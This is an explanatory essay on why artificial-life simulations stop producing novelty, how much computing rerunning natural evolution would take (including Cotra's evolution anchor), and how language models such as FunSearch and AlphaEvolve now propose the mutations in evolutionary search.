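The York participants who thought that simulations lack a necessary ingredient suggested several candidates. Besides a shortage of computing power, researchers have blamed fixed goals that mislead the search, environments that offer nothing new to live on, missing preconditions, genetic encodings that cannot express anything new, and limits from the theory of computation. Controlled experiments support the explanations about goals and preconditions, but only in a few simple worlds. The evidence about environments and encodings is mostly indirect, the claims about major transitions are conjecture, and the computational limits have been proved for idealised systems.

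More than one explanation may be right, because simulations stall in different ways. Dolson, Vostinar and Ofria, in *What's holding artificial life back from open-ended evolution?*, propose measuring the obstacles to innovation instead of open-endedness. A run may lack change, new strategies, growing complexity or growing diversity, the four properties that their MODES toolbox later measured. In one of Chan's Lenia worlds, copies of the first creature filled the grid and evolution went no further. Tierra's programs kept changing, but eventually produced only neutral variants. Erwan Plantec's Flow-Lenia run lost most of its species. A remedy for one of these failures may not fix another. For instance, when Chan raised the mutation rate, he got variety for a while before getting goo.

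### Goals that mislead the search

Suppose a robot has to reach an exit four metres to the north, but a U-shaped wall, open to the south, is in the way. The robot scores higher the closer it ends up to the exit. A robot that drives straight ahead gets stuck against the back of the U, one metre from the exit. A robot that tries to go round the wall must first drive three metres east, which leaves it five metres from the exit. If the trial ends before it gets within a metre of the exit, it scores worse than the robot that got stuck. Selection therefore removes the ancestors that a successful robot would need, and researchers call such a score deceptive.

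Novelty search, an algorithm by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, ignores the exit. It scores each robot by

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k,

where d₁ to dₖ are the distances from its final position to the k nearest final positions of other robots, including an archive of earlier ones. The first robot to get stuck behind the wall scores well, but the hundredth scores almost nothing, and selection starts to favour robots that end up elsewhere. In the harder maze of Lehman and Stanley's *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), novelty search found a way to the exit in 39 of 40 runs, while selection for closeness found one in only three.

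The method depends on the walls around the maze. *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, by Soros, Cheney and Stanley, recounts that robots able to wander outside can keep reaching new places without ever learning to navigate. Lehman and Stanley's remedy was a minimal criterion, a basic level of competence that every candidate must reach before its novelty counts. In this case, a robot had to stay inside the maze.

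MAP-Elites, the algorithm that found the elbow-walking robot, avoids deception in another way. It keeps the best candidate for each combination of features, so a mediocre candidate survives if no better one has the same combination, and its descendants may be excellent. But a person chooses the features. If a researcher divides the ground contact of each of six feet into five levels, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Once every combination has a candidate, the algorithm can only replace candidates with better ones.

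POET, which Rui Wang, Lehman, Jeff Clune and Stanley introduced in 2019, also changes the problems. It pairs simulated two-legged walkers with obstacle courses, mutates the courses, and keeps new ones that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It periodically tries walkers on each other's courses. Some walkers mastered courses on which the same learning method failed when it trained a walker from scratch, so skills from other courses had evidently helped. However, the original courses had only a few kinds of obstacle, such as gaps, stumps and rough ground. POET could combine these and make them harder, but it could not invent new kinds.

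Researchers have also applied this approach to Lenia. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) describes a system that ranks patterns on several objectives and favours those that differ most from the rest. It produced diverse patterns, which the paper presents as a step towards open-ended evolution rather than an example of it.

The maze results are strong evidence that a fixed goal can stop a search early. Soros and Stanley (2014) argue in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution through the Artificial Life World* that the problem is more general. Nobody knows in advance which discoveries will lead to further ones, so any score that ranks some individuals above others may eliminate a lineage that would have led to later discoveries. The EQU lineage in Avida was nearly lost this way, because a mutation that halved its fitness turned out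 to be a necessary step.

Deception cannot be the whole explanation, because both Tierra and Chan's Lenia had no goal and still stalled. Letting the goal change as the population evolves does not fully solve the problem either. Danny Hillis evolved sorting programs together with the lists that tested them, rewarding lists that the programs failed to sort. The resulting programs were consistently better and faster than those he evolved with fixed tests. But as Taylor points out in *Creativity in Evolution*, such populations still compete at a game that somebody specified and cannot develop a different one.

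### Worlds that offer nothing new

Tierra's programs live among other programs, so their surroundings change as they evolve. Taylor thinks this keeps evolution going for a while but mostly produces more of the same, because the programs can do so little to one another. They can run a neighbour's code, which is how parasites arose, but they cannot write to it or take it apart. Taylor uses "creative evolution" to mean bigger changes than these, such as a new sense, the ability to fly, or a new kind of individual like the first multicellular organism.

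He also objects that Tierra has no matter. When a program copies itself, the new instructions appear in memory without having to be collected from anywhere, so a dead program is useless as food. In nature, an organism's body is a store of material and energy for others, which leads predators to evolve and their prey to evolve defenses. Without such stores, a simulated world has no food webs.

Taylor reached this view after building his own system, Cosmos, which he describes in his doctoral thesis, *From Artificial Evolution to Artificial Life* (1999). Cosmos held several thousand self-copying programs on a grid. The programs had to collect energy tokens from their surroundings to run, and they could move and exchange messages. Taylor hoped that multicellular programs would evolve.

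They did not, and neither did parasites. Taylor had expected no parasites because programs in Cosmos could not normally read each other's code. The programs improved mainly by gaining instructions for collecting energy and losing instructions they did not need. Both kinds of improvement run out, because a program has only so much useless code to lose, and adaptive evolution effectively stopped when programs collected too much energy. In many runs it stopped when programs much longer than the ancestor took over. Cosmos normally gave longer programs more processor time, so they could collect more energy. Evolution did not break down in this way when Taylor made processor time independent of length.

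Taylor started nine runs with programs that reproduced sexually, but programs that reproduced asexually soon replaced them in every run. Some populations acquired what he calls a cancer, a mutation that added an instruction to the end of the program each time it reproduced. The mutation spread at first but eventually killed the population, unless the added instructions happened to collect energy.

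A more varied environment helped in one experiment. When energy was plentiful at one side of the grid and scarce at the other, programs of different lengths settled in different regions, and some also differed in their ability to move. Taylor is cautious about such results. In 19 runs that differed only in their random numbers, every run differed significantly from at least a third of the others on several measures. He repeated each later experiment at least nine times.

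Cosmos shows how a population can use up the improvements its world allows, but it does not test Taylor's diagnosis, because he never built the richer world he recommends. Later systems have adopted parts of his recommendation. The Kempner worlds and Flow-Lenia both conserve matter, and the Kempner agents eat their dead, yet the Kempner beach run and Plantec's Flow-Lenia run both settled down. So conserving matter is not enough to prevent a stall, at least at the scales tried so far. Both results are compatible with Taylor's broader complaint about restricted interactions, since the Kempner agents had only nine built-in actions.

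Taylor and colleagues report that Nathaniel Virgo told the York workshop that changing environments and coevolution might be unnecessary. He thought it mattered more to have a very large space of possible organisms in which small steps connect many different solutions and the fitter solutions are usually more complex. Steen Rasmussen, who designs simple artificial cells, supported the call for richer environments. In simulations, his cells evolved only a faster metabolism. But he warned that adding chemical complexity without a plan tends to produce "black tar", and he knew of no principle for deciding where to add it.

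### Four conditions and a world to test them

Soros and Stanley tried to list what open-ended evolution requires in any world, including worlds quite unlike the Earth. They assume that evolution already works reasonably well, with a suitable genetic representation and enough space, and propose four further conditions:

1. Individuals must meet a nontrivial minimal criterion before they reproduce, and the first individual must already meet it.
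2. New individuals must create new ways of meeting the criterion.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves where and how to interact with the world.
4. The size and complexity of individuals must have no limit in principle.

On Earth, an organism meets the criterion for reproduction by surviving long enough to build a copy of itself. Trees illustrate the second condition, that new organisms must create new ways to meet the criterion, because they made it possible to live like a giraffe. Soros and Stanley deliberately leave competition out of their four conditions and treat fitness as a by-product of the criterion. They do not claim that the conditions are sufficient for open-ended evolution.

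To test them, they built Chromaria, a flat world of coloured pixels. A creature is a coloured shape with a field of colour sensors, a compass and a neural network. It starts at the centre and gets one attempt to "plant" itself, which succeeds if the mix of colours under its sensors is close enough to the mix in its own body. It then stays there as part of the scenery and eventually has offspring. Creatures that fail disappear. At first, creatures can plant only on the coloured border and the white background. Later ones can also plant on the bodies of earlier ones, so a creature with a new colour can give others a new place to plant.

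Soros and Stanley removed the second condition in their control runs by making creatures unable to sense one another, so nothing new to plant on ever appeared. They ran five normal and five control runs in each of two worlds with different borders, for 50,000 reproductions per run. The population spread and took on new colours in every normal run but in no control run. The variance in where creatures went was 1,273 in the normal runs and 380 in the control runs of one world, and 1,579 and 625 in the other.

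Soros and Stanley conclude that the condition is necessary. Their experiment shows that it matters in Chromaria, but the design nearly guarantees that result, since a creature can hardly evolve to plant on something it cannot detect. Part of the increase in variance may also come from having more places to plant. The result is more interesting as a reply to Taylor, because Chromaria's creatures diversified without eating one another or competing for matter. Tierra shows that new opportunities are not enough. Its hosts gave parasites a new way to reproduce, and the parasites did the same for hyper-parasites, but Tierra still stopped producing anything new.

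Soros, Cheney and Stanley then varied the criterion itself, in 50 runs of 350,000 reproductions that each took five to seven days. They sorted the creatures' colour mixes into 216 bins, then counted how many bins each run ever filled and how many separate clusters the occupied bins formed at any one time.

| Required colour match | Runs | Bins filled, of 216 | Average number of clusters | Outcome |
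|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 51 | 1.3 | The world hardly changes |
| 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 | 2.2 | Steady, orderly diversification |
| 75% | 10 | 216 | 8.6 | The widest range of behaviour |
| None, every creature reproduces | 10 | 216 | 12.2 | Chaos, then no planting at all |

In the runs without a minimal criterion, the creatures eventually stopped trying to plant, and many crashed into walls. Soros and colleagues take this as confirmation that a minimal criterion is necessary, but the runs show only that evolution needs some kind of selection. When every creature has an offspring, the population no longer meets Lewontin's condition of differential reproduction, so mutations damage planting and selection does nothing to preserve it. Selection by competition might have preserved planting too.

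The three criteria differed in one number, and that number determined whether the same world, with the same first creature, stagnated or diversified. Most simulations have a similar criterion implicit in their rules, such as how much energy a creature needs to reproduce, and their designers may have set it too high or too low without knowing.

The runs with the intermediate criterion also complicated the second condition. As more complex creatures planted themselves, they made their world richer but the colours in it harder to tell apart. Some creatures stopped using colour and instead moved in a smooth arc, planting when their compass showed a certain heading.

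Neither study tests whether individuals must choose their own interactions. Channon's later work on Geb is relevant to the condition about size, because complexity stopped growing unless he enlarged both the world and the maximum size of the neural networks.

### Encodings and major transitions

Even in a rich world, evolution can produce only what the genes can describe. Von Neumann's self-copying machine shows one way an encoding can limit evolution. It has a constructor A, which builds whatever a tape describes, a copier B, which duplicates the tape, and a controller C, which runs the other two in order. The tape can also describe extra machinery D. A mutation in the description of D changes D in the offspring and leaves reproduction intact, but a mutation in the description of A, B or C usually ends the lineage.

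Taylor applies this scheme to Tierra, where the operating system performs the functions of A and C, so a program consists of the copier B and possibly some D. But Ray's ancestor could only copy itself, so it had no D that mutations could safely change. Taylor would prefer to have the simulated physics copy any sequence, as a genetic algorithm does, and make a sequence's survival depend on its other effects in the world. Without those effects, all sequences would do equally well and selection would have nothing to act on.

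One of the Google experiments supports him, since populations solved more of the harder polynomials when the system did the copying for them. The eye experiment is a simpler example of a limiting encoding, since improvement resumed after the researchers allowed a new kind of mutation. Both experiments show that a population can stop improving with one encoding and then make further progress with another, but neither shows that a better encoding would prevent a stall altogether.

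But someone had to supply the new encoding. The biologist Conrad Waddington argued in 1969 that open-ended evolution needs mutations that rewrite the genetic program as well as mutations that insert new values into it. In Holland's Echo, the software interprets each agent's letters as attack, defence, trade and so on, and no mutation can change that interpretation. The theorist Howard Pattee concludes that the machinery for reading the genes must be part of the organism and made of the same material as the rest of the world, so that it can evolve too.

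Taylor adds that real materials have many properties at once, so a structure that evolves for one purpose may prove useful for another, as stray electromagnetic coupling did in Thompson's circuit. A simulated object normally has only the properties its programmer gave it. This is a plausible reason why evolution has more to work with in the real world, but Taylor presents it as a direction for research and has no simulation that demonstrates it.

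A major transition, such as the one from single cells to the first animals, would change the encoding more radically. Cosmos produced none, although Taylor did not search for them systematically. The cells in DISHTINY do form groups that reproduce, but its designers wrote the rules for groups and the rewards for joining them.

Two speakers at York argued that major transitions must run out in any finite world. Guillaume Beslon reasoned that larger individuals form smaller populations, in which a beneficial mutation is less likely to spread. David Ackley described the end point as a single individual that lives forever. For example, if every new individual contained 100 of the old ones, a million cells would make 10,000 individuals after one transition, 100 after two and one after three. Geb, which has at most 400 organisms, would have at most four after the first transition.

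This argument suggests that small worlds are very unlikely to produce repeated transitions, but it does not explain why simulations fail to produce even one. It also applies to the Earth. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who popularized the idea of major transitions, thought that the transitions in the history of life might easily never have happened and that there may be no more. If open-ended evolution required an endless series of them, natural evolution would not be open-ended. The York participants disagreed about whether known evolutionary mechanisms are enough to explain major transitions.

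### Limits from the theory of computation

A computer simulation follows fixed rules, which raises the question of whether it can, in principle, produce anything new. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2018) address this in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*. They consider deterministic systems in which a computable rule fixes the state at every time step, and assume infinitely many possible states.

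Their starting point is a limit on how much information such a system can contain. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces x. Anyone who knows the rule S, the initial state M₀ and the time t can compute the state Mₜ, so

K(Mₜ) ≤ K(S) + K(M₀) + K(t) + a constant.

The rule and the initial state never change, so only the number of steps can add to the information needed to describe a simulation's current state. Writing the number one billion takes about 30 bits, so the state after a billion steps takes at most a few dozen bits more to describe than the rule and the initial state. Simulated mutations don't change this limit if they come from a pseudo-random generator, because the generator is part of the rule and its seed is part of the initial state.

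This does not mean that nothing interesting can happen, because K is a poor measure of what biologists mean by complexity. It is highest for random strings. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues first call a system open-ended for a complexity measure C if, at any time t, a later time t′ exists with

C(Mₜ′) > C(Mₜ).

They notice that this is too easy. A program that lists all strings of zeros and ones in order meets the definition when C is K, although it does nothing that resembles evolution. They therefore define strong open-endedness, in which complexity may not fall back much after it has risen. For any earlier time i and later time j,

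C(Mᵢ) ≤ C(Mⱼ) + γ(j),

where the allowance γ must grow more slowly than complexity itself. They also use measures that give random strings a low value. One is sophistication, which roughly measures the structured part of an object's shortest description. Another is a version of logical depth, which reflects how much computation it takes to produce an object from a short description.

With these definitions they prove that a strongly open-ended system must be undecidable. A problem is undecidable if no single algorithm answers every case correctly, and the standard example is whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. The problem here is to determine when the system will reach states that are adapted to its environment. They call a state adapted if a short program can reconstruct a description of the environment from it. If an algorithm could always predict when such states would occur,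 the system's complexity could not keep growing stably.

The theorem is compatible with simulating evolution in computers. Ordinary computer programs are the original source of undecidable problems, and Hernández-Orozco and colleagues end their paper with a computable system, first proposed by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, that is strongly open-ended by their definition. The theorem rules out a simulation that is open-ended in this sense and whose successes somebody could always predict by a shortcut.

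It also does little to explain why actual simulations stall. A deterministic program on a real computer must eventually repeat a state, because the computer's memory is finite. But Tierra's soup alone holds 300,000 bits and so has 2^300,000 possible contents, and no run lasts nearly long enough to be forced to repeat. Tierra also seems to have the property that the theorem requires. According to Taylor's thesis, its programs can in principle carry out any computation, and with unlimited memory that would make some questions about their future undecidable. Tierra stalled anyway, so undecidability is not enough to prevent stalling, though it may be necessary.

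*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues, 2025) looks for mechanisms related to undecidability that might help simulations avoid stalling. The simulated networks have 100 nodes, each either on or off. A random table determines each node's next value from the current values of a few others. An ordinary network is deterministic, so it eventually returns to an earlier state and then repeats the same cycle forever.

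Their measure, Ω, is high when a network spends long periods in several different long cycles. It approaches zero if the network stays in a single cycle or behaves as pure noise. They ran 1,000 networks for a million steps each at each connection density tested, and compared ordinary networks with versions that had an added mechanism. Some of these versions switched between several sets of rules. Others contained rules that contradicted each other, or "modal" rules, which made an outcome necessary or merely possible depending on the context.

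The ordinary networks scored close to zero. When all nodes updated together, switching between rule sets scored highest in sparsely connected networks, and modal rules scored highest in densely connected ones. When the connections were less even and random groups of nodes updated at different times, switching scored almost nothing, while modal rules still did well at high density. Randomly altering the rules at every step did poorly throughout. So random disturbance alone doesn't keep a network moving between long-lasting patterns, and the best mechanism depends on how the network is built.

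The link to undecidability is loose. All the added mechanisms introduced chance, which the ordinary networks lacked under simultaneous updating. The 2018 theorem does not apply to a network of 100 nodes, because it has a finite number of states. López-Díaz and colleagues describe the mechanisms as "undecidability-adjacent" and Ω as an indicator of one aspect of open-endedness. They also fixed the set of nodes in advance, which rules out the kind of novelty that Waddington and Pattee had in mind. Above all, nothing in these networks reproduces or is selected, so the results cannot show why an evolving population stops producing anything new.

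## How much computing would it take to repeat natural evolution?

Roman Yampolskiy blamed a shortage of computing power for the failure to evolve software, and the same excuse could be made for any stalled simulation. Natural evolution had a whole planet and billions of years. It produced human intelligence without anyone planning it, and several writers have concluded that people can therefore build intelligence too. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the situation to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means, and if evolution can do that, people can probably do it before long.

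*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two arguments that AI is achievable because evolution produced intelligence. The first is that evolution's success suggests the problem is not extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it by their own methods. The second is that engineers could repeat evolution's search by running genetic algorithms on computers fast enough to match natural selection. Only the second depends on how much computing evolution needed, but both fail if the evolution of intelligence was a freak event.

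### The selection effect

The fact that humans exist doesn't show that intelligence is easy to evolve. Anyone who wonders about the odds lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, whether that happens on nearly every planet with life or on only one in 10^1000.

How damaging this is depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from the people who exist. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, and after tails only one person in a hundred is, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, you should also favour hypotheses on which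 more observers exist. Tails is then a hundred times as likely as heads before you see your room number, and seeing it makes the odds even.

On the self-indication assumption, the objection almost disappears, because a universe where intelligence evolves easily contains vastly more observers like us. But someone who reasons this way should go on believing that intelligence evolves easily even if the biological evidence were a trillion trillion to one against it, and Shulman and Bostrom recognise that many people will find this objectionable. On the self-sampling assumption alone, the objection stands, and the evidence has to come from things that observers would not necessarily find on their own planet.

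Octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use separately from humans. The last common ancestor of the two was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Crows, whose last common ancestor with humans lived about 300 million years ago, make tools in the wild, and a crow called Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food. Elephants are a third example of intelligence that evolved separately. Since evolution got from primitive nervous systems to complex learning several times, that step cannot have required extraordinary luck, at least from that starting point.

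The starting point may also have been lucky. Eyes evolved in many lineages, but they all use a family of proteins already present in a common ancestor. An obscure feature of the ancestral worm could similarly have helped brains evolve. In slides on the subject, Shulman lists three possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily from such a worm, the last step from clever animal to human is hard, or the worm happened to have a brain that was easy to extend. Human-level intelligence evolved only once, but this is weak evidence that the last step is hard, because the first species to develop technology may prevent a second from evolving.

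The timing of evolution provides another clue. Brandon Carter and Robin Hanson modelled the path to intelligence as a series of "hard steps", each of which would take longer on average than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps within time t is proportional to tⁿ. If the Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and 1.1 billion remain, the share of successful planets that succeed as early as ours is

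(4.4 / 5.5)ⁿ = 0.8ⁿ.

This is 21 per cent for seven steps, about 1 per cent for twenty and about two in ten billion for a hundred. The Earth's history may therefore include a few extremely lucky events, but probably not dozens. The model also implies that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated.

However, it puts no limit on how improbable each step was. Carter himself used the timing to argue that intelligence is rare. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than planets become uninhabitable, we would expect to find ourselves earlier in the Earth's history, and he saw no reason why the time it typically takes to evolve should happen to match the lifetime of a star.

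Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects do not seriously weaken the evolutionary argument. They make a good case for the period after the first nervous systems. The earlier period is much less certain, but a programmer may be able to skip some of it, as Ray skipped the origin of life by writing Tierra's first organism himself.

### The evolution anchor

Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing needed to repeat evolution by counting neurons. The world has about 10^19 insects, which would have 10^24 neurons in total if each had as many as a fruit fly. Allowing for other animals brings the total to 10^25. Simulating one neuron for one second takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations with a very simple model and around ten billion with a very detailed one. They calculated that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second,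 though the operation counts they list put the lower end nearer 10^34. The fastest supercomputer of the time could perform 10^16.

The best-known later estimate is in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). Cotra wanted to know when developers could afford to train a "transformative" AI, one that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She made six estimates of the computing required, each based on a biological quantity such as the size of the genome or the activity of a brain over a lifetime. The largest, the evolution anchor, is the computation performed by all animal brains since neurons first appeared.

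| Quantity | Cotra's estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10^16 seconds | Neurons are roughly 600 million years old |
| Animals alive at once | 10^21 | Today's nematode worms number 10^20 to 10^22 |
| Operations per second per animal | 10^4 | The nematode *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses |

Multiplying these gives 10^41 operations. The estimate treats the average animal as a worm because tiny animals were probably always about as numerous as they are now. Today's humans perform about as much brain computation as all the nematodes, but there were no humans for nearly the whole period. Shulman and Bostrom's count of neurons, combined with their simple neuron model, would give 10^44 operations over the same period.

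Cotra did not expect anyone to rerun evolution, and her evolution anchor is mainly a cautious upper estimate. She gave it a probability of about 10 per cent, with another 10 per cent for needing even more computing and the remaining 80 per cent for routes that need less. Three of these routes assume that developers scale up ordinary neural networks, with median estimates from 10^31 to 10^38 operations.

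### Fourteen orders of magnitude

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, the most of any training run whose size it lists as known. The gap is therefore

10^41 / (5 × 10^26) = 2 × 10^14,

or about fourteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten). According to Epoch AI, the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, closing the gap takes log(2 × 10^14) / log 5, or about 20 years from Grok 4. The uncertainty in the growth rate, from fourfold to sixfold, gives a range of 18 to 24 years. If computing only doubled each year, it would take 48 years. At the pace Shulman and Bostrom reported for ordinary computers in 2012, a tenfold gain every 6.7 years, it would take 96.

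The growth rate matters more than the figure for Grok 4. Epoch AI warns that the figure relies on vague public statements by xAI, but even a tenfold error would move the date by less than a year and a half. But fivefold annual growth is unlikely to last for twenty years. About a third of the progress in scaling since 2018 came from longer training runs, and Epoch AI expects that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Leading developers have also increased their use of computing faster than the world's supply has grown, because they use only part of that supply. Epoch AI explains that once they use most of it, their growth will depend on total production, and companies already spend nearly a trillion dollars a year on AI infrastructure.

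Energy is an even clearer obstacle. Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's carbon emissions implies that training used about 310 million kilowatt-hours. At the same efficiency, 10^41 operations would take more energy than the Earth receives from the sun in 50,000 years. Building more data centres would not be enough without enormous improvements in hardware.

### Is the anchor too low or too high?

The anchor doesn't include the computing needed to simulate the world in which brains evolved. Ahuja and Schmidt review this and other criticisms in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft from a 2023 mentorship project. Following examples from the forecaster Nuño Sempere, they estimate that running a computer suitable for the game Minecraft throughout the 10^16 seconds would take 5 × 10^27 operations. A supercomputer simulating the atmosphere would add 4 × 10^29. Both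 figures are negligible beside 10^41.

These figures are reassuring only if all 10^21 animals can share one such computer. If each animal needed its own Minecraft computer for its body and surroundings, the total would be 5 × 10^48. The blogger Meandering Moose counted atoms instead and got 10^60 operations, assuming one operation per atom per second. Ahuja and Schmidt think a real molecular simulation would take much more computing than that. Including the omitted environment could therefore add almost nothing or more than nineteen orders of magnitude, depending on how detailed a world has to be for intelligence to evolve in it. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours on that question and made little progress.

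Cotra says she may have missed other computation, such as what cells performed before there were neurons. The selection effect could also raise the total, since a rerun might not be as lucky as the Earth was. Ege Erdil estimated that the effect adds at most six orders of magnitude. He also argued that it might add nothing, because the abilities that matter for general intelligence evolved within the last ten million years, while hard steps in Hanson's model are typically some 300 million years apart.

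Equally good reasons suggest that the anchor is too high. Much of natural selection had little to do with intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Cotra adds that natural populations were probably much larger than the search required, and that an experimenter could design cleaner tests of ability than survival in the wild. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10^23 operations to train, less than the world's animals perform in one second on Cotra's figures. If AI training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons.

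Nobody knows how far the required computing could be reduced. Shulman and Bostrom write that the reduction could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. The project would be impossible with the smallest reduction but could run on an ordinary computer with the largest.

Another approach is to estimate how much computation the Earth's energy supply could have supported. Erdil began with the sunlight the Earth receives and the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit of information. After rough deductions for inefficiency, he arrived at 10^45 operations over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt instead used the efficiency of the human body and the human brain, and got 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40. They regard these as conservative upper limits, since most living things probably process information less efficiently than humans do. However, the limits apply to what organisms computed, and simulating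 a physical process can take far more energy than the process itself.

Starting from Grok 4 and assuming fivefold growth each year, the estimates compare as follows:

| Assumption | Operations | Years |
|---|---|---|
| A better-designed search saves ten orders of magnitude | 10^31 | 6 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt's lower energy limit | 2 × 10^40 | 19 |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10^41 | 20 |
| Erdil's energy limit | 10^45 | 26 |
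| Cotra's anchor with Erdil's largest correction for luck | 10^47 | 29 |
| A Minecraft computer for every animal | 5 × 10^48 | 31 |
| One operation per second for every atom | 10^60 | 48 |

The narrow range of years is misleading because it comes from assuming that exponential growth continues. Ahuja and Schmidt's correction to Cotra amounts to one year of growth, while the choice of environment amounts to decades.

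### Fifty-eight million births

The simulations described earlier were tiny by comparison. In the Avida experiment on the evolution of EQU, each population had 3,600 programs and ran for about 16,000 generations. If each generation replaced the population once, each population had about 58 million births. A typical long run of Geb had about ten times as many.

Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived on Earth. The lower figure is too low if it includes bacteria and similar single-celled organisms, since more than 10^30 of those are alive now, but it is reasonable for animals alone. If Cotra's 10^21 worms each left one surviving offspring a year for 600 million years, there would have been 6 × 10^29 births, about 10^22 times as many as in the Avida run.

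Avida's failure to evolve intelligence is no evidence against the evolutionary argument, since life on Earth had far more births than Avida did and still spent most of its history as single cells.

The stalls are better evidence, because a run that is merely too short should still be improving when it ends. Many runs had stopped improving, and most of the Avida runs that Wiser and colleagues extended stayed below their predicted ceilings. Matching the computation in natural evolution is not enough if the simulated world allows no further improvement.

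But time or size did limit some runs. A minority of the continued Avida runs exceeded their ceilings, and complexity in Geb kept growing as Channon raised the system's limits, though only logarithmically. Raising those limits by a factor of 10^22 would mean doubling them about 73 times, so if the trend continued, the gain would be only about 73 times what a single doubling adds. Extrapolating that far would be rash, but the trend gives no reason to expect that size alone would make Geb anything like the natural world.

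The stalls weaken the plan to rerun evolution, but they hardly affect the argument that engineers will find their own way to build intelligence. Defenders of the plan can fairly reply that the stalled worlds were much poorer than the Earth and that a richer one might keep evolving. But the 10^41 estimate assumes that simulating the world takes almost no computing, so anyone who gives this reply also has to accept a higher estimate.

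## What changes when language models write the mutations?

Rerunning natural evolution would take so much computing partly because most mutations have no effect or are harmful. Since 2022, researchers have tried to reduce the share of useless mutations by having a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text and code, write each change. The rest of the loop still works like a genetic algorithm, but the variation is directed, because the model is given the program and generates changes meant to improve it.

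### From random edits to proposed ones

Suppose a program has five bugs and fails its test until all five are fixed. If a random edit fixes a given bug once in a thousand tries, fixing all five at once takes about 10^15 tries. Selection cannot favor partial fixes, because a program with four bugs fixed scores no better than one with none fixed. A programmer would read the code and fix the bugs, and a language model trained on code can often do the same.

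In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and colleagues replaced random mutation with language models trained on changes that programmers had made to public code. On deliberately broken programs, random mutation fell further behind the models as the number of bugs to fix at once increased. The researchers then combined a model with MAP-Elites and evolved Python programs that build simulated walking robots, starting from a few handwritten examples.

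In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch applied the idea to open problems in mathematics. One is to find the largest number of points that can be chosen from an eight-dimensional grid, with three positions in each dimension, so that no three lie on a line. People wrote a program that adds points one at a time in order of priority, and the language model rewrote only the short function that assigns the priorities. The best function produced a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496.

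### AlphaEvolve

In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe FunSearch's successor. FunSearch evolved functions of up to 20 lines and drew millions of samples from small models. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines across a whole file and needs only thousands of samples from stronger models.

The user supplies a complete program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that may change. The user also writes the evaluator, a function that runs a candidate and returns one or more scores. Each round then goes as follows:

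1. The system draws a parent from an archive of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, with instructions and any background the user has provided.
3. The model replies with edits, each giving a passage of the parent's code and its replacement.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program, and the system stores promising results in the archive.

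The archive draws on MAP-Elites and on models in which several populations evolve separately, to keep one early success from taking over. In the paper's illustration, the program trains an image classifier. The language model adds layers to the network and replaces the training method with a variant that its output describes as generally better. A random mutation would be very unlikely to make several matching changes like these, and the preference for the variant comes from the language model's training, not from selection.

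AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices in the usual way takes eight multiplications, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 matrix of blocks, so applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a procedure that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Procedures with fewer than 49 already existed, but they either worked only in an arithmetic with two numbers or could not be applied repeatedly to larger matrices. AlphaEvolve found its procedure by evolving a program that searches for such procedures, which took 15 mutations.

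Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75 per cent of them and improved on it in about 20 per cent. Some improvements were tiny, such as an arrangement in which 593 spheres, instead of 592, touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. A scheduling rule it evolved for Google recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources, and faster matrix code cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, although other design tools later in the process found the same simplification.

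To test whether evolution mattered, the researchers ran a version that gave the model the original program every time instead of its improved descendants. With the same amount of computing, this version did markedly worse on both problems they tested. So accumulating changes did help, and the model was not simply retrieving the answers. A version that used only a small model also did worse.

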